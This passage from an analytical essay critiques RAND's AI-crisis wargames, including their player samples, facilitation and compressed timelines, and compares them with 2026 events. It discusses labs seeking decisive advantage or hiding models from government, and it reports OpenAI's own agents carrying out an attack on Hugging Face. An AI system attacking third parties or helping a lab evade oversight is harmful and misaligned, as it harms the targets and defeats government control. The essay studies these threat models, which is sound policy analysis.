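Smith and colleagues report that of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session of 12 players had no senior official and only one staff member. Because most players were analysts, and RAND invited officials whose work involved AI or who had shown an interest in it, the players were better informed about AI, on average, than a real cabinet would be. Real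 officials might take much longer than these players to believe a lab's claim.

Larger samples don't fix this. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises on an AI-generated virus with 119 participants, but they too were officials, analysts and subject experts. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on losing control of AI combines 26 games from five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, so adding up the totals in RAND's reports could count some sessions twice.

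Facilitators also shape the results. In RAND's format, they lead a discussion of options prepared by the officials' fictional staff, so participants are less likely to consider an option that isn't on the list. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, which makes the four sessions harder to compare. In games with a lab player, somebody has to decide whether a hack succeeds or a secret leaks, and nobody has data on how often either would happen to a lab near a decisive advantage.

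A two-hour game also removes most of the delays a lab would hope for. Players can bypass normal procedures by saying they would, without having to find a statute, persuade Congress or defend an order in court. A better test of a lab-led exit would let a separate lab team hide its model, give the government team only the legal powers that exist, and have a player act as a judge. The organizers would set the odds of a leak before play began and record the date of every discovery and order.

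### What happened in 2026

Players in RAND's exercises were right that Washington would need its own way to check what a model can do. The White House ordered classified tests of models' hacking abilities only after Anthropic had announced Mythos. Players had also asked for plans written in advance, but officials had to improvise their response to Fable 5.

In Two Moonshots, players who started with a Chinese crash program often looked for ways to help American labs. Real officials in 2026 first faced models that could hack, and they restricted Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. Whether the president treats a lab as an asset or a danger may therefore depend on which alarming fact reaches him first.

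Attribution of the real attack on Hugging Face depended on OpenAI, which in July traced the attack to its own agents and disclosed it. The tracing took about a week, the same interval that RAND allows between the turns of Robot Insurgency, though players in the game learn who is responsible from a briefing. A lab that had planned such an attack would have had strong reason not to disclose its role.

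Real officials were also less aggressive toward China, at least in public, than many players in Cyber Surprise. When American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models, the US government tightened its chip rules and kept talking to Beijing. But this threat was milder than LING MAO, because the Chinese labs were still behind.

RAND's format has no players representing courts or voters, but both mattered in 2026. A judge gave Anthropic some relief within a month, and in November voters changed the majority in Congress. Both events would have come too late for a lab whose plan depended on the next three weeks, but a lab with a nine-month lead would have had time to benefit from them.
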